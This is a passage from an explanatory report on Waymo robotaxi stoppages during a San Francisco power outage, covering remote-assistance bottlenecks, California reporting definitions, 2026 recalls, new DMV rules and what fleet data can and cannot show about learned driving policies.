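SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says its records undercount the incidents because staff put their normal duties ahead of writing reports. Waymo logged about 38 stops for every incident the city recorded, although many of those stops may not have bothered anyone. Waymo's records were also incomplete, since it knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

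None of these delays would count toward a crash rate, and most would not count toward a rate of unfinished trips, because nearly every car eventually drove on.

### Hundreds of cars asking for help at once

In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, safety researcher Philip Koopman says that asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, but it caused trouble in San Francisco because hundreds of cars needed help at the same time.

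Suppose 800 cars each drive for 10 minutes before needing help, and each request takes a remote worker one minute. With 40 workers, the company can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car waits W minutes for its turn, the number of requests per minute is

800 ÷ (10 + W + 1).

This equals 40 when W is 9, so each car spends half its time standing still, waiting 9 minutes and getting help for one. With 60 workers the wait falls to about 2.3 minutes, and with 73 it nearly disappears if requests arrive evenly. On a normal day, if each car needed help only once every three hours, five workers could handle the same fleet.

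These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell city officials its ratio of remote workers to cars, according to SFCTA. They still show why testing one car at a time can't reveal this kind of failure. A simulated car that gets its answer after ten seconds would have a short delay and a perfect success rate. To find the problem, researchers would have to simulate the whole fleet and the people who help it.

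Robotaxis have also blocked roads when there was no power cut. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes police video of a deputy constable who had to drive away an empty Waymo car because it was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

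### Who counts the stops

In California, two agencies collect data on stopped robotaxis, and they define a stop differently. Before the CPUC adopted its rule in 2024, companies in its programmes didn't have to submit detailed information about stops without a collision. The rule defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that only an expert reviewing each stop could determine whether the car needed the help.

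The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated cars, adopted its own rule in April 2026. Under the rule, a stop counts as a "vehicle immobilization" only if the car is in an active traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Companies must report how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stopped at once.

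| Event | Crash report | CPUC stoppage event | DMV immobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car blocks an ambulance for 20 minutes while waiting for remote advice, then drives on | No | Yes | No |
| A car blocks a lane for ten minutes until a firefighter drives it away | No | Yes | Yes |
| A car creeps across a junction and holds up a bus for a minute | No | No | No |

The DMV's definition would have covered at most 4% of the stops during the power cut. The CPUC's definition is much broader, but San Francisco can't see the detailed reports, including how long each stop lasted, because Waymo claims they are confidential. The two rules could therefore leave a city without data on a car that blocks an ambulance and then drives on.

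### Completed trips and travel times

The closest published figure to a success rate is the share of requested trips that Waymo provides. In the last quarter of 2025, it fulfilled 95.5% of 3.9 million requests in California, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Requests can also fail because no car is available or the customer cancels, so this isn't the success rate of the driving policy. The rate was 0.2 percentage points higher than in the previous quarter despite the power cut, since one bad evening hardly affects a three-month average.

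It is harder to tell whether robotaxi trips take longer than trips with human drivers. A fair comparison would need each trip's start time, end time and route, matched with human-driven trips on the same streets at the same hour. Platform Aeronaut notes that the public versions of the CPUC filings may leave out trip details, or whole tables, while the agency reviews confidentiality claims.

Restrictions on where the cars can drive also affect travel time. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026. A 20 km trip takes 12 minutes on a freeway at 100 km/h but about 34 minutes on city streets at an average of 35 km/h. If people switch to their own cars as a result, the order could also change how many of them crash, and Waymo's crash rate wouldn't include those crashes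 or the added travel time.

### Making the cars more decisive

After the power cut, Waymo made its cars less hesitant at dark traffic lights. In a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), Waymo said that the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment, when it had chosen to be especially cautious. An update would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could navigate "more decisively". By the end of January 2026, Waymo could mark an area as blacked out to reduce requests, and had set up alerts for sudden surges in them.

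There is no good public measure of whether this led to more crashes or violations. Waymo's overall record shows no sign of a rise in serious crashes. Hawkins, in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, reports a 92% advantage over human drivers after 170 million miles. After 271.3 million miles, the advantage was 95%. But dark traffic lights account for so few miles that even a large increase in danger there would barely affect these figures.

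Waymo's cars failed to stop in several other situations in 2026. In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV's freeway order followed three more cases near Burlingame of cars entering construction zones, and one of a car trying to get past a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic.

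Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, for driving in closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police used hand signals. Rivers (2026) says in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles, though another report gave 3,871.

Nothing published links the recalls to Waymo's update after the power cut, which concerned dark traffic lights, so there is no published evidence that fixing one problem caused the opposite one. A car may also enter a closed lane because it doesn't recognise the closure, which is a failure of perception rather than overly aggressive driving. A proper test would compare stops, violations and near misses at the same kind of junction before and after an update. Crashes alone would be a poor guide, since Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane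 problem.

### Rules against blocking the road

California's new rules go beyond reporting. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out several duties and powers:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- When emergency officials close off an area electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
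- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or the weather in which its cars drive.
- Police can issue a notice when an automated car commits a moving violation.

The first two duties address the problems in San Francisco, where dispatchers waited on hold and a car was still blocking a fire crew 21 minutes after the first warning. But a company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still take 40 minutes to move a car. The two-minute rule is stronger, but it only requires the company to direct its cars to leave, which doesn't help if a car is stuck.

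The notices look weaker than traffic tickets. The California State Assembly points out that they carry no set penalty, whereas a person who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. Police could start issuing the notices in July 2026, and companies have to respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026).

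Companies must also report their mileage to the DMV, which should make it possible to calculate California crash rates for operators other than Waymo. They must report hard braking too, but only for vehicles with a testing permit and on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. This excludes fleets that carry paying passengers and much of the slow city traffic where a hesitant car might brake for no reason.

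The main federal reporting rule still covers only crashes. In July 2026, however, NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that companies fix it (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). It wanted changes by the end of the month (KFBK News Radio, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026). A San Francisco supervisor has proposed fining companies whose cars get in the way of emergency services (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

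A duty to clear the road can conflict with safety. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Staying stopped would have blocked the road but spared the pedestrian further injury. Rules against obstruction therefore need an exception for cars that have just had a collision or can't identify what is around them.

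### What fleets reveal about learned policies

A robotaxi's safety record isn't enough to determine whether reinforcement learning produces safe drivers, because the system also relies on imitation of human driving, maps, hand-written rules and remote staff. By suspending service during the power cut, Waymo's managers also kept the cars out of difficult traffic that might have raised their crash rate.

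Each company also chooses where and when its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's published record covers five areas, while The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that it operates in 15 US cities, where the cars keep meeting unfamiliar situations. A good record in Phoenix is limited evidence of how the cars will perform in a city with snow.

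Fleet data also cannot be used to check the simulated rates. Waymo had 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips in California in late 2025, or about one in 14,000. The best framework at Song and Zhang's junction had a collision rate of about 1 in 21. The difference is weak evidence about the training methods, because Song and Zhang built a small, crowded junction to provoke conflicts, and most of a robotaxi's trip is uneventful.

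A fleet could provide better evidence if the company randomly assigned two versions of its software to cars on the same streets. Even then, injury crashes are so rare that the test would take a very long time. If the versions have r₁ and r₂ crashes per million miles, the distance each must drive, in millions of miles, is

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²,

with the same error rates as in the earlier formulas for sample size. To detect a 20% improvement on Waymo's rate of 0.67, each version would need about 527 million miles, almost twice what the fleet had driven in total by June 2026. Long stops are probably much more common than injury crashes, so a comparison of stops would need far fewer miles. The CPUC already receives the data that such a comparison would start from.
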